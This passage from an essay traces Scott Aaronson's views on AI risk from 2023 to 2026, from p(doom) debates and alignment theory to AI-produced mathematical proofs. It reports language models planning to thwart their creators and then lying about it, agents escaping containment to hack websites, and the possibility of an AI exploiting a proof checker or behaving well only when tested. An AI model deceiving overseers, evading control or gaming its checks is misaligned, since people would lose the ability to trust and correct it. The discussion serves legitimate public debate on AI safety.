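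He also described what would move him towards the Orthodox camp. One thing was an AI that deceived people for its own purposes, copied itself across the internet and covered its tracks. Another was a test that people could mark even if an AI outperformed every human, with a score agreed in advance to be dangerous. He suggested mathematical problems that were open in 2023, such as the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, because mathematicians can check a proof they could never have found. If scores were trending towards the dangerous range, he would have an argument for halting AI development that he could explain to any government. Without such a warning, he saw little chance of persuading the world to stop. This is a reasonable point about politics, but a sudden jump in AI ability would be just as deadly if it were hard to prove in advance. In a 2023 comment in *Robin Hanson and I discuss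 the AI future*, he wrote that extinction by AI can happen at most once, which he took as a reason for radical uncertainty and urgent research.

### Whether to withdraw GPT

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot built on GPT, known by its codename Sydney, which declared its love to one reporter and berated another. Users had also got ChatGPT to play an unrestrained alter ego. Many people wrote to Aaronson to say that OpenAI and its rivals were gambling with humanity's future. In *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson observed that two camps who mostly despised each other now both wanted to keep such models from the public. The "ethics" camp worried about bias, misinformation and corporate greed, while the "alignment" camp worried that AI could kill everyone on Earth.

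The alignment camp argued that if OpenAI couldn't stop ChatGPT from turning evil on request, it had no hope of controlling GPT-6 or GPT-7, which might destroy the world or help someone build a biological weapon. They saw present safety measures as stopgaps that might do harm by making people complacent. Aaronson answered that a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and that, as far as he knew, nobody had died. He thought curiosity should outweigh fear until the harm reached at least 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. The count did not stay at zero for long. Filan added a note to their interview about a man who had killed himself after discussing suicide with a chatbot. GPT-3's good record is also weak evidence about the safety of the later models that the alignment camp feared.

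Aaronson argued that if safety advocates called every rude or mistaken answer a dangerous failure, the public would soon stop listening, and might not listen when the danger was real. He wanted to save such terms for cases where someone had been harmed or had used a model for purposes such as fraud or propaganda.

Some in the ethics camp argued both that GPT was an overhyped autocomplete with no common sense and that it was so dangerous that companies had to shut it down. Aaronson found it hard to see how both could be true, and he suspected these critics of contempt for ordinary users, whom they expected GPT to fool. But the two claims are reasonably consistent, because a product can be dangerous when it doesn't work, as faulty brakes are.

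When critics asked who gave companies the right to release these models, Aaronson asked who had given earlier inventors the right to release the printing press, cars or the internet. He argued that a ban would also need force, as the War on Drugs did, or lasting boycotts and shaming. He also argued that caution can do harm. The activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but they made nuclear plants slow and expensive to build, which left the world more dependent on fossil fuels. He added that if global warming turned out to prevent an ice age, the activists would have been right after all. He took the example as a reason to distrust every detailed story about the future, hopeful or grim.

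His main reason for keeping GPT was wonder. He thought a model clever enough to be terrifying would probably also be clever enough to prove deep theorems or explain what came before the Big Bang, and he wanted to know what it would find. He defined a person's Faust parameter as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

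### The case against terror

The next month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson addressed a question from friends in the San Francisco Bay Area. They approved of his safety work but kept asking why he didn't seem sadder while doing it.

He began by restating the case for doom in terms a medieval peasant could follow. In this version, an alien has arrived that may soon be much cleverer than we are. It might kill us, and its friendliness so far proves nothing because it could be biding its time, so we must control it completely or destroy it. He then argued that persecutors, from school bullies to Pol Pot, have always reasoned this way about people they found too clever, and that rejecting such reasoning was central to his own morality. He concluded that he couldn't fear an AI merely for being alien and clever when it had not yet hurt anyone.

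Aaronson called this an emotional answer to an emotional question. It fails as an argument about risk because the bullies were wrong about what their victims would do, and nobody yet knows what a superintelligence would do. He expected Yudkowsky to easily find at least thirty differences between the two cases.

He had a more substantial doubt about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He still accepted that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist. In 2012 he had defended that possibility by pointing to brilliant people who chase orgasms. In 2023 he used the same example for nearly the opposite purpose, saying that such people exist but that it usually takes some effort to pull intelligence and goals so far apart. He argued that education has made people better at getting what they want and has also improved what they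 want, by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. He therefore believed only in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", on which intelligence and goodness are far from the same thing but not quite at right angles.

He offered the Second World War as a test, arguing that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the better scientists. The war is poor evidence for this. One reader replied that Stalin's army had done most of the fighting against the Nazis, and another that Fritz Haber, a brilliant chemist, had developed poison gas for Germany in the First World War.

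Yudkowsky made a more fundamental objection, that all of Aaronson's evidence came from human beings, who share most of their emotions and much of their culture. He argued that an alien mind could reflect on its goals just as carefully and settle on different ones, and that a mind that started out wanting to make paperclips would not reason its way to kindness. Aaronson replied that he meant only the minds people were likely to build. He expected them to resemble GPT, which has no single obvious goal, and to learn about the world and how to behave as part of the same process. He relied on human evidence because he had no other kind, and he was far more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about what anyone could learn about future AIs just by thinking. When another reader asked why human analogies should then make him confident, he said they didn't, but they lowered his estimate of the danger just enough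 that he could no longer tell whether AI was more likely to destroy the world or to save it. He returned to the subject in a 2025 debate with Nate Soares of MIRI, which he announced in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The last premise was that a world without advanced AI is dangerous too. In the comments on his November post, Aaronson had put the chance of human extinction from any cause within a century at one in six or more. Nuclear war and runaway climate change had worried him long before GPT, and AI might help with them. In March he estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central role in saving humanity. He favoured continuing AI research with extreme caution. He was less decided in *Quips are what I've got*, where he wrote that he had no belief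 system that could settle whether AI progress should pause.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and others had already read the Faust parameter as Aaronson's estimate of the chance of doom, and the confusion became easier when his March estimate was also 2%. The Faust parameter is the risk he would accept for a particular prize, while the March figure is the risk he thought existed. Someone could have a Faust parameter of 2%, believe the real risk was 30%, and want to stop at once. One reader thought even 2% was insane and asked whether Aaronson would bet his children's lives at those odds. Aaronson answered that the knowledge might let them live for millions of years, or save them from whatever would otherwise kill them.

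### Betting everything

In *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (March 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander responded to Aaronson's passage on nuclear power. He agreed that excessive caution had done great harm in fields such as nuclear power and housing, and that technology in general was a great bet. But he noted that under the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to stake on favourable bets, one should never stake everything.

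Suppose a coin pays even money and lands in a gambler's favour 60% of the time. If she stakes all her money on each of ten tosses, she ends up on average with about six times what she started with, but only because she has a 0.6% chance of winning every toss and multiplying her money by 1,024. In all other cases she loses everything. Under the Kelly criterion, she would stake 20% of her money each time, which makes it grow fastest in the long run and never leaves her with nothing. Most technologies resemble these smaller bets because civilization survives when they go wrong, but developing a technology that could kill everyone is like staking everything.

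If humanity takes a 2% risk of extinction once, it has a 98% chance of survival. If it takes that risk 35 times, and the risks are independent, its chance of survival is 0.98^35, or about 49%. Aaronson could fairly reply that his Faust parameter covers a single exchange, in which humanity takes one risk and gets all the answers. But companies release one model after another, and each might carry its own risk and supply only some of the answers.

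Taken literally, the Kelly criterion is too strict. It maximizes the expected logarithm of the gambler's wealth, which approaches minus infinity as wealth approaches zero, so it forbids any chance of ruin, however small. Aaronson believed that every option carries some risk of extinction, in which case the criterion gives no guidance. One can still compare the overall chances of survival. If the risk for the century without advanced AI were one in six, and AI added a separate 2%, then AI would improve humanity's odds only if it cut the other risks from 16.7% to just under 15%. Aaronson had no evidence that it would. This calculation also leaves out the option of building the same AI later, when it might be safer.

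### Five possible worlds

In April 2023, Aaronson and Boaz Barak set out possible futures for AI in *Five Worlds of AI*, without giving them probabilities. They modelled the essay on a 1995 paper in which the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that correspond to different answers to P versus NP and related questions in cryptography.

They first asked whether AI progress would stall. If it does, perhaps because better performance requires too much data and computing power, the result is AI-Fizzle. If it doesn't, the next questions are whether civilization recognizably continues and whether the outcome is good. If civilization remains recognizable, the good outcome is Futurama, where AI remains a tool and does about as much good as the industrial revolution. The bad one is AI-Dystopia, where similar technology leads to mass surveillance, lost jobs and rule by a tiny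 elite. If civilization changes beyond recognition, AIs have become something like a new species. In Singularia they act like benevolent gods toward people, and in Paperclipalypse they wipe people out through hostility or indifference.

A reader pointed out that this helps explain why the two camps from February talked past each other. The ethics camp was arguing about Futurama and AI-Dystopia, and the alignment camp about Singularia and Paperclipalypse. In the Metaculus forecasting question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), 245 forecasters gave Futurama a 29.9% chance, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%, leaving about a quarter for the rest.

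Yudkowsky complained that the essay associated Paperclipalypse with an AI that has one strong, peculiar goal. He wrote that a mind with a thousand small desires would be just as deadly if some of them called for using up the nearby galaxies and none called for happy humans. Barak answered that a thousand boundless goals were much the same as one. He also expected even a very intelligent AI to be unsure about the distant future, and so to preserve other species in case they proved useful. Even if he was right, an AI could preserve some humans without leaving them in charge.

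Aaronson and Barak thought different worlds called for different laws. For Futurama, they favoured trials before mass release, as with drugs, and antitrust rules to keep power from concentrating. In Paperclipalypse, they thought ordinary rules could delay catastrophe by a few years at most, and that only something like a worldwide, militarily enforced shutdown might prevent it. They therefore suggested that one might concentrate on the other worlds "for methodological reasons alone". This applies Aaronson's rule about tractable research to policy, but the rule works less well there because they had just named a policy that might help.

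### His mistake and his 2%

In December 2023 people on Twitter mocked Aaronson for saying, in his 2009 dialogue with Yudkowsky, that human-level AI might plausibly take thousands of years. He had made a similar guess in 2008. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson agreed that he should have taken the prospect of rapid progress more seriously. In his defence, he noted that hardly anyone had foreseen what larger neural networks would do. Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a "key", and Aaronson had not trusted Kurzweil's method because the dates it gave were too precise. In 2014 Aaronson had wondered why nobody trained a chatbot on all the text on the internet, but he assumed that the experts had a good reason not to.

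Aaronson concluded that he had handled his uncertainty wrongly. He had thought it modest to say "for all I know, thousands of years," but he had demanded proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, not from those who expected things to go on as before. He resolved never again to use ignorance as an excuse for assuming that everything will stay basically the same. Yudkowsky had told him something similar in 2008.

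The same post explained his p(doom), the probability a person gives to AI causing an existential catastrophe. He joked that he had reached 2% by a rigorous method, taking the geometric mean of the roughly 50% that his rationalist friends might consider sane and the roughly 0.1% that his other friends might. That mean is about 2.2%. He said this ensured that both camps would sneer at him equally. The figure is therefore a compromise between other people's opinions and is not independent evidence about the risk.

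The event that Aaronson's 2% estimate covered also changed. In March it was the generative AI race playing a central causal role in human extinction, which could include people using AI to kill everyone. In December he said that he had given the figure for a narrower event, the classic scenario resembling the paperclip maximizer. He put a much higher probability, without giving a figure, on an existential catastrophe that involved AI in some way, because he expected AI to be involved in nearly everything. He imagined that people would then argue over whether to blame AI or capitalism.

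## What he has concluded since 2024 as AI advanced

In February 2024, while still at OpenAI, Aaronson gave a talk in Florida called *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. In it he turned from the dangers of AI to the question of what purpose people would still have if AI went well and could do nearly any mental task as well as they could.

He complained that people kept confusing whether AI will match or displace humans with whether it will ever "truly think". He called one form of this mistake "Justaism", the argument that because GPT is "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" giant autocomplete, an AI takeover must be "justa" fantasy. Once, when a commenter on his blog insisted that GPT only seems to interpret, learn and judge, Aaronson replied that in that case it would only seem to change civilization.

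He also accused sceptics of changing the test each time AI passed it. By his account, they treated chess as the summit of human strategy until a computer beat Garry Kasparov, then said they had expected it and made Go the real test. After Go, the test became a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Aaronson had bet the computer scientist Ernest Davis $100 that an AI would manage this by 2026, and models reached that standard in 2025. He proposed a thesis that sceptics could check: AI built by current methods will, within years, match or beat the best humans in any contest with objective rules, provided it has enough examples to learn from and the contest wasn't designed to tell humans from machines.

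Davis answered in the comments that this rewrote history. He said that everyone he knew outside IBM had been astonished when its Watson program won Jeopardy, that everyone was still impressed by the machine victory at Go even afterwards, and that people disagreed about what such results implied for the future. Aaronson conceded that this was true of some sceptics, but he remembered others who had belittled each milestone as soon as a machine passed it. Davis had a point, because someone can be impressed by every result on the list and still doubt that it is much evidence about a takeover.

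Aaronson's thesis covers only objective contests, and he looked outside them for what is distinctively human. An AI might write 5,000 songs in the style of the Beatles, but the Beatles also changed what people wanted from music. He never wanted to frame a picture an AI had made for him, since he could get a thousand equally good ones by refreshing the page, whereas a person has one life and has to commit to a few works.

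That difference would disappear if somebody could copy people too. Aaronson thought physics might prevent this, because the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If a person's identity lies entirely in which neurons fire, the theorem doesn't matter, since ordinary information is easy to copy. But if identity depends on molecular details, nobody could duplicate a person and keep the original.

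He ended with the idea of aligning AIs by training them in a kind of religion. Its first commandment would be to value intelligent beings that exist only once, let them live freely and defer to their wishes. A reader objected that bacteria and quantum computers are also hard to copy, and Aaronson replied that he valued the combination of intelligence and unclonability. A bigger difficulty is that developers don't know how to make an AI hold any value reliably, so the idea gives alignment a goal but no method. Aaronson said he wasn't sure the idea helped, and that being special is no defence against an AI that doesn't care about that.

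### From OpenAI to a group in Austin

Aaronson's two years at OpenAI ended in 2024, the year the company disbanded the Superalignment team he had belonged to. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, listened to an interview Aaronson gave after leaving and thought it confirmed his worst fears. Shapira argued that OpenAI had no idea how to make powerful AI safe and was recklessly pushing ahead when it should have slowed down. Sutskever's weekly requests for a mathematical definition of an AI being good to people fit the claim that OpenAI didn't know how to make AI safe, though they also show that he was looking for the right thing. But Shapira's main complaint was about the pace of development, which the requests don't address. By 2025 Aaronson was making a similar complaint, writing that AI companies were racing each other furiously and discarding explicit commitments to safety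 and transparency once these got in the way.

Aaronson kept working on alignment theory. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, a post from spring 2025, he announced a large grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy to build a group at the University of Texas. He hoped it would act as a "consulting shop" for alignment researchers with theoretical problems. When a reader asked why alignment needed theory if AI had advanced without much of it, Aaronson repeated an argument Sutskever had made to him in 2022. For most purposes, it is enough to try a method and see that it works, but a safety method that has worked on every system so far may fail on the first one that is smarter than its makers.

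He described the group's questions in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk to a British government workshop in October 2025. The most precise question comes from Christiano, his former student, who had founded the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley. It concerns a neural network that takes 2n bits as input and outputs n numbers, where an input is catastrophic if it makes all the numbers negative. If the network's weights are random and each output is as likely to be negative as positive, any given input has a 1 in 2^n chance of being catastrophic. There are 2^(2n) possible inputs, so about 2^n of them should be catastrophic, and it would be an enormous coincidence if none were.

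Christiano's No-Coincidence Conjecture is that such a network always has a reason for its good behaviour. More exactly, it should have a short, quickly checked certificate that distinguishes it from a random network with high confidence. If he is right, people could in principle show, without trying every input, that some networks never misbehave. Aaronson is sceptical, because he suspects that a network which avoids every catastrophic input by chance would usually do so for reasons nobody could extract from its weights.

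He and John Dunbar, an undergraduate at Austin, worked out which random networks the conjecture makes sense for, though they did not settle the conjecture itself. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and passes the total through a fixed activation function. Aaronson and Dunbar proved that, in networks exponentially wider than they are deep, different inputs lead to uncorrelated outputs exactly when this function averages zero over a standard bell curve. A popular function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4. After one wide random ReLU layer, two unrelated inputs have a similarity of about 0.32, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and each further layer brings the similarity closer to 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives nearly the same output for every input, so asking about its rare bad inputs is pointless. Subtracting the average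 from ReLU fixes this problem.

Eric Neyman, also at the Alignment Research Center, asked whether a short digest of a model's training could be as useful to an inspector as the full record. Aaronson found a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption, in which a suitable digest exists but computing it seems to require factoring a huge number. He also reported that several younger theorists had found technical problems in the 2022 result behind his hidden off switch. He now wanted to define a backdoor that an AI could remove only by damaging its own abilities.

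Aaronson argues that alignment is, from one point of view, a problem about unfamiliar inputs. Any model a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it loves humans and would never help build a biological weapon. It may mean this, or it may know that it is being tested. Existing theorems provide almost no information about how a model will behave on inputs unlike those in its training, so they can't show which is true. He admitted that after several years he had a collection of examples but no systematic account of what theory could do. By October 2026 he had also announced a course at Austin on AI alignment theory.

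### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Aaronson said in 2023 that certain kinds of AI deception would move him towards the Orthodox camp, and by spring 2025 he was reporting some of them. He told a reader that researchers had seen "completely unequivocal examples" of language models planning to thwart their creators' instructions and then lying about it, though only in research settings and with no known serious damage.

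A few weeks later Aaronson read a draft of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone on Earth. He wanted everyone who cares about the future to read it. He recalled that in 2008 he and most of his colleagues had found such worries "comically premature", and wrote that it would have been better not to have needed both events and the book to change his mind. Since he had failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares, he thought the least he could do was update his views.

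He was still much less confident of doom than the authors were. He did not know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the way that will matter in practice. He also doubted a scene in which an AI invents self-copying nanotechnology that consumes the Earth's surface within days, because he was sure there must be practical bottlenecks they hadn't fully accounted for. But he thought a reader who accepted even a quarter of the book should conclude that governments need to be more cautious and that citizens should press them if they refuse.

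One commenter argued that people who ignored AI risk in 2015 had been right anyway, since a ten-year head start had produced little useful alignment research. Aaronson agreed "absolutely". In 2008 he had asked Yudkowsky's followers what exactly they wanted him to do, and he still thought it a good question. He also thought Yudkowsky might have hastened the danger, because his warnings drew rich people's attention to advanced AI and contributed to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2025 the question of what to do had straightforward answers, such as regulation for safety and transparency and more alignment research. Aaronson therefore took back his forecast about AI but kept his view that early research could have achieved little.

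Paul Topping was among those who were not persuaded. He complained that doom scenarios put future AI into a world with only today's defences, like predicting an asteroid strike a century from now while assuming no progress in deflecting asteroids. It is fair to ask any detailed scenario to account for better defences, but his objection depends on defences improving at least as fast as the threat. Aaronson answered that reasonable people in 2015 would also have dismissed the idea of AI passing the Turing test and writing term papers.

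That weekend he was due to debate the orthogonality thesis with Soares at LessOnline, a bloggers' conference in Berkeley. A reader had argued against the thesis by saying that making paperclips and curing disease both require industry and scientific research, so an AI with either goal would pursue general progress. Aaronson replied that this is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals require similar means, and that people who fear AI believe it too. His own doubts were about strong versions of the claim that intelligence has no bearing on morality. Applied to humans, that claim would mean that having a PhD makes someone no less likely to become a Nazi. He called it a huge question without an obvious answer, a more tentative position than the Pretty Large Angle Thesis of 2023. In February 2026 Aaronson hosted Soares in Austin for a public talk on the book.

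### From one lemma to "The Age of Wonders and Terrors"

In *The QMA Singularity*, a post from September 2025, Aaronson described his first paper in which an AI supplied a key step of the main proof. QMA is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a quantum computer can check a proof given as a quantum state. Freek Witteveen and Stacey Jeffery had shown how to make the chance of rejecting a correct proof doubly exponentially small. In the paper, Aaronson and Witteveen proved that no method can do better if it treats the checking procedure as a black box.

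For this they had to show that the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that depends on a parameter θ could not start near 0 and then linger extremely close to 1. Aaronson asked GPT-5. Its first answer was confident and wrong, so he explained the error, and within half an hour the model suggested adding up 1/(1−λ) over all the eigenvalues λ. This sum becomes huge when any eigenvalue approaches 1, and it is a ratio of polynomials in θ of limited degree, which restricts how it can change with θ.

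Aaronson thought he and Witteveen would have solved the problem in a week or two, but said he would have called a student clever for making the same suggestion. Readers pointed out that the technique is standard in random matrix theory, and one proposed a simpler function that also seemed to answer one of the paper's open questions. Aaronson agreed that the step should have been obvious to him, but replied that a machine greatly speeds up discovery if it fills in what researchers should have seen. He added that models had done much worse on similar problems a year earlier.

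AI advanced much faster over the next year. In May 2026, Shapira's livestream *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance* covered an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős that a GPT model had just resolved, along with Aaronson's thoughts on "the last days of human relevance". In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. People and AI both made crucial contributions, and OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computing.

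In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) began his response with what sceptics like him had said twenty years earlier. They had thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would burst out of a hacker's basement and take over without warning. They expected to see signs first, and thought it would be time to panic only after AI agents had broken out of containment and conspired to hack websites in pursuit of strange goals, and AIs had solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize.

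Aaronson says that these things have now happened, and asks the sceptics to keep their word and not invent a harder test. To check his own honesty, he imagines sending the past few weeks' news back to 2006, and admits that he would have called it the beginning of a Singularity. He concludes that the Singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads the dishwasher, but he expects that nobody will ever again need him to prove a theorem. He describes this as the sceptical position of 2006, updated with the facts since then. He grants that talk of AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion, but says that people are now being asked to believe only the front-page news. He writes that, by any fair accounting, Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge civilization would face in our lifetimes, and he himself was wrong.

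This argument works well against anyone who really set those tests, but it is weaker as evidence of how dangerous AI is. A proof about fluids demonstrates an AI's ability but not how it will use that ability. The escapes from containment bear more directly on whether AIs will stay under control. Aaronson also concedes less about doom than his tone suggests, since Yudkowsky could be right about which challenge matters most but wrong that humanity will almost certainly fail it. Aaronson still sees "enormous uncertainty" about the future, which he expects to depend on how well people direct AI towards human flourishing. The warning signs came before any takeover, as the old sceptics and his own Reform camp had predicted, though they help only if people act on them.

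He gave no new p(doom) with this argument. His November posts about AI and mathematics don't give one either, and they propose no policy. His 2025 call for regulation and more alignment research is more specific than anything in those posts.

### Results in his own field

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, an event Aaronson named *The Mathocalypse*. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is extremely hard for many optimization problems. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, and had never doubted the conjecture when many colleagues did. She found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help and its central construction struck her as "alien craziness", but she expected to learn a lot from it.

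Some of the other results answered questions Aaronson had cared about for decades. One settled how much quantum computers can reduce the number of times an algorithm must look up its input, for a broad class of yes-or-no problems that had been a favourite of his since 1998. Another solved a problem he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

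In November a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used an internal Claude model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture, which Aaronson posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. The conjecture is that if a low-degree polynomial in many bits stays between 0 and 1 and varies appreciably, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it. An ordinary algorithm can then imitate a quantum one on most inputs by repeatedly looking up an influential bit, so a quantum algorithm can't need vastly fewer look-ups to answer yes-or-no questions about random data.

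In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) was pleased to have been right and awestruck by the new world he was living in. He was also disappointed, because he thought people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. And he was tired of results arriving faster than anyone could digest them. He had to correct a claim, posted to 137,000 followers on X, that the proof had killed the dream of quantum supremacy. The proof rules out only a kind of advantage that he and Ambainis had already conjectured not to exist.

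On 20 November, language models apparently proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026) discussed the result in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, whose title uses a dismissive name for language models. He noted that no AI result certified by Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, had yet needed a retraction. But he wanted people to repair Lean's known weaknesses urgently, because a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit them to certify something false. The same concern applies to any scheme in which people rely on a program to check an AI cleverer than they are.

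Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The determinant and the permanent of a table of numbers are sums of the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign, which makes it easy to compute. The proofs show that no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the table's size.

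In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reported that he had cut his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, takes exponential time. He raised it to 96% after the result that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns arithmetic circuits. Small changes make sense because 3-SAT could take less than exponential time and still be far too hard for any polynomial-time algorithm, and a result about arithmetic circuits does not settle what ordinary computers can do.

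These figures measure his confidence that the statement is true, not that a proof is close. His view of how close a proof is changed much more. OpenAI next determined exactly how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two large matrices must grow with their size. This included proving a lower limit, which Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, on 25 November, he wrote that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

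In 2023, Aaronson had suggested the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP as tests whose results might justify halting AI development. That plan required people to agree in advance on what score would be too high, and nobody did. When the first of the two was solved, he did not call for a halt. He wrote that the past week was very much how he had always imagined the start of a Singularity, and that he hoped it would "merely" be one for hard mathematics.

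That hope has some basis. Mathematics has objective rules and answers that a computer can check, and under his 2024 thesis, AI would win in those conditions. Pinker's point from 2022, that experiments run at the pace of the physical world, still applies to medicine and engineering, but much less to AI research, most of which happens on computers. In November, Aaronson reported, without saying that he agreed, that many of the smartest people he knows expect AI to begin improving itself, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months.
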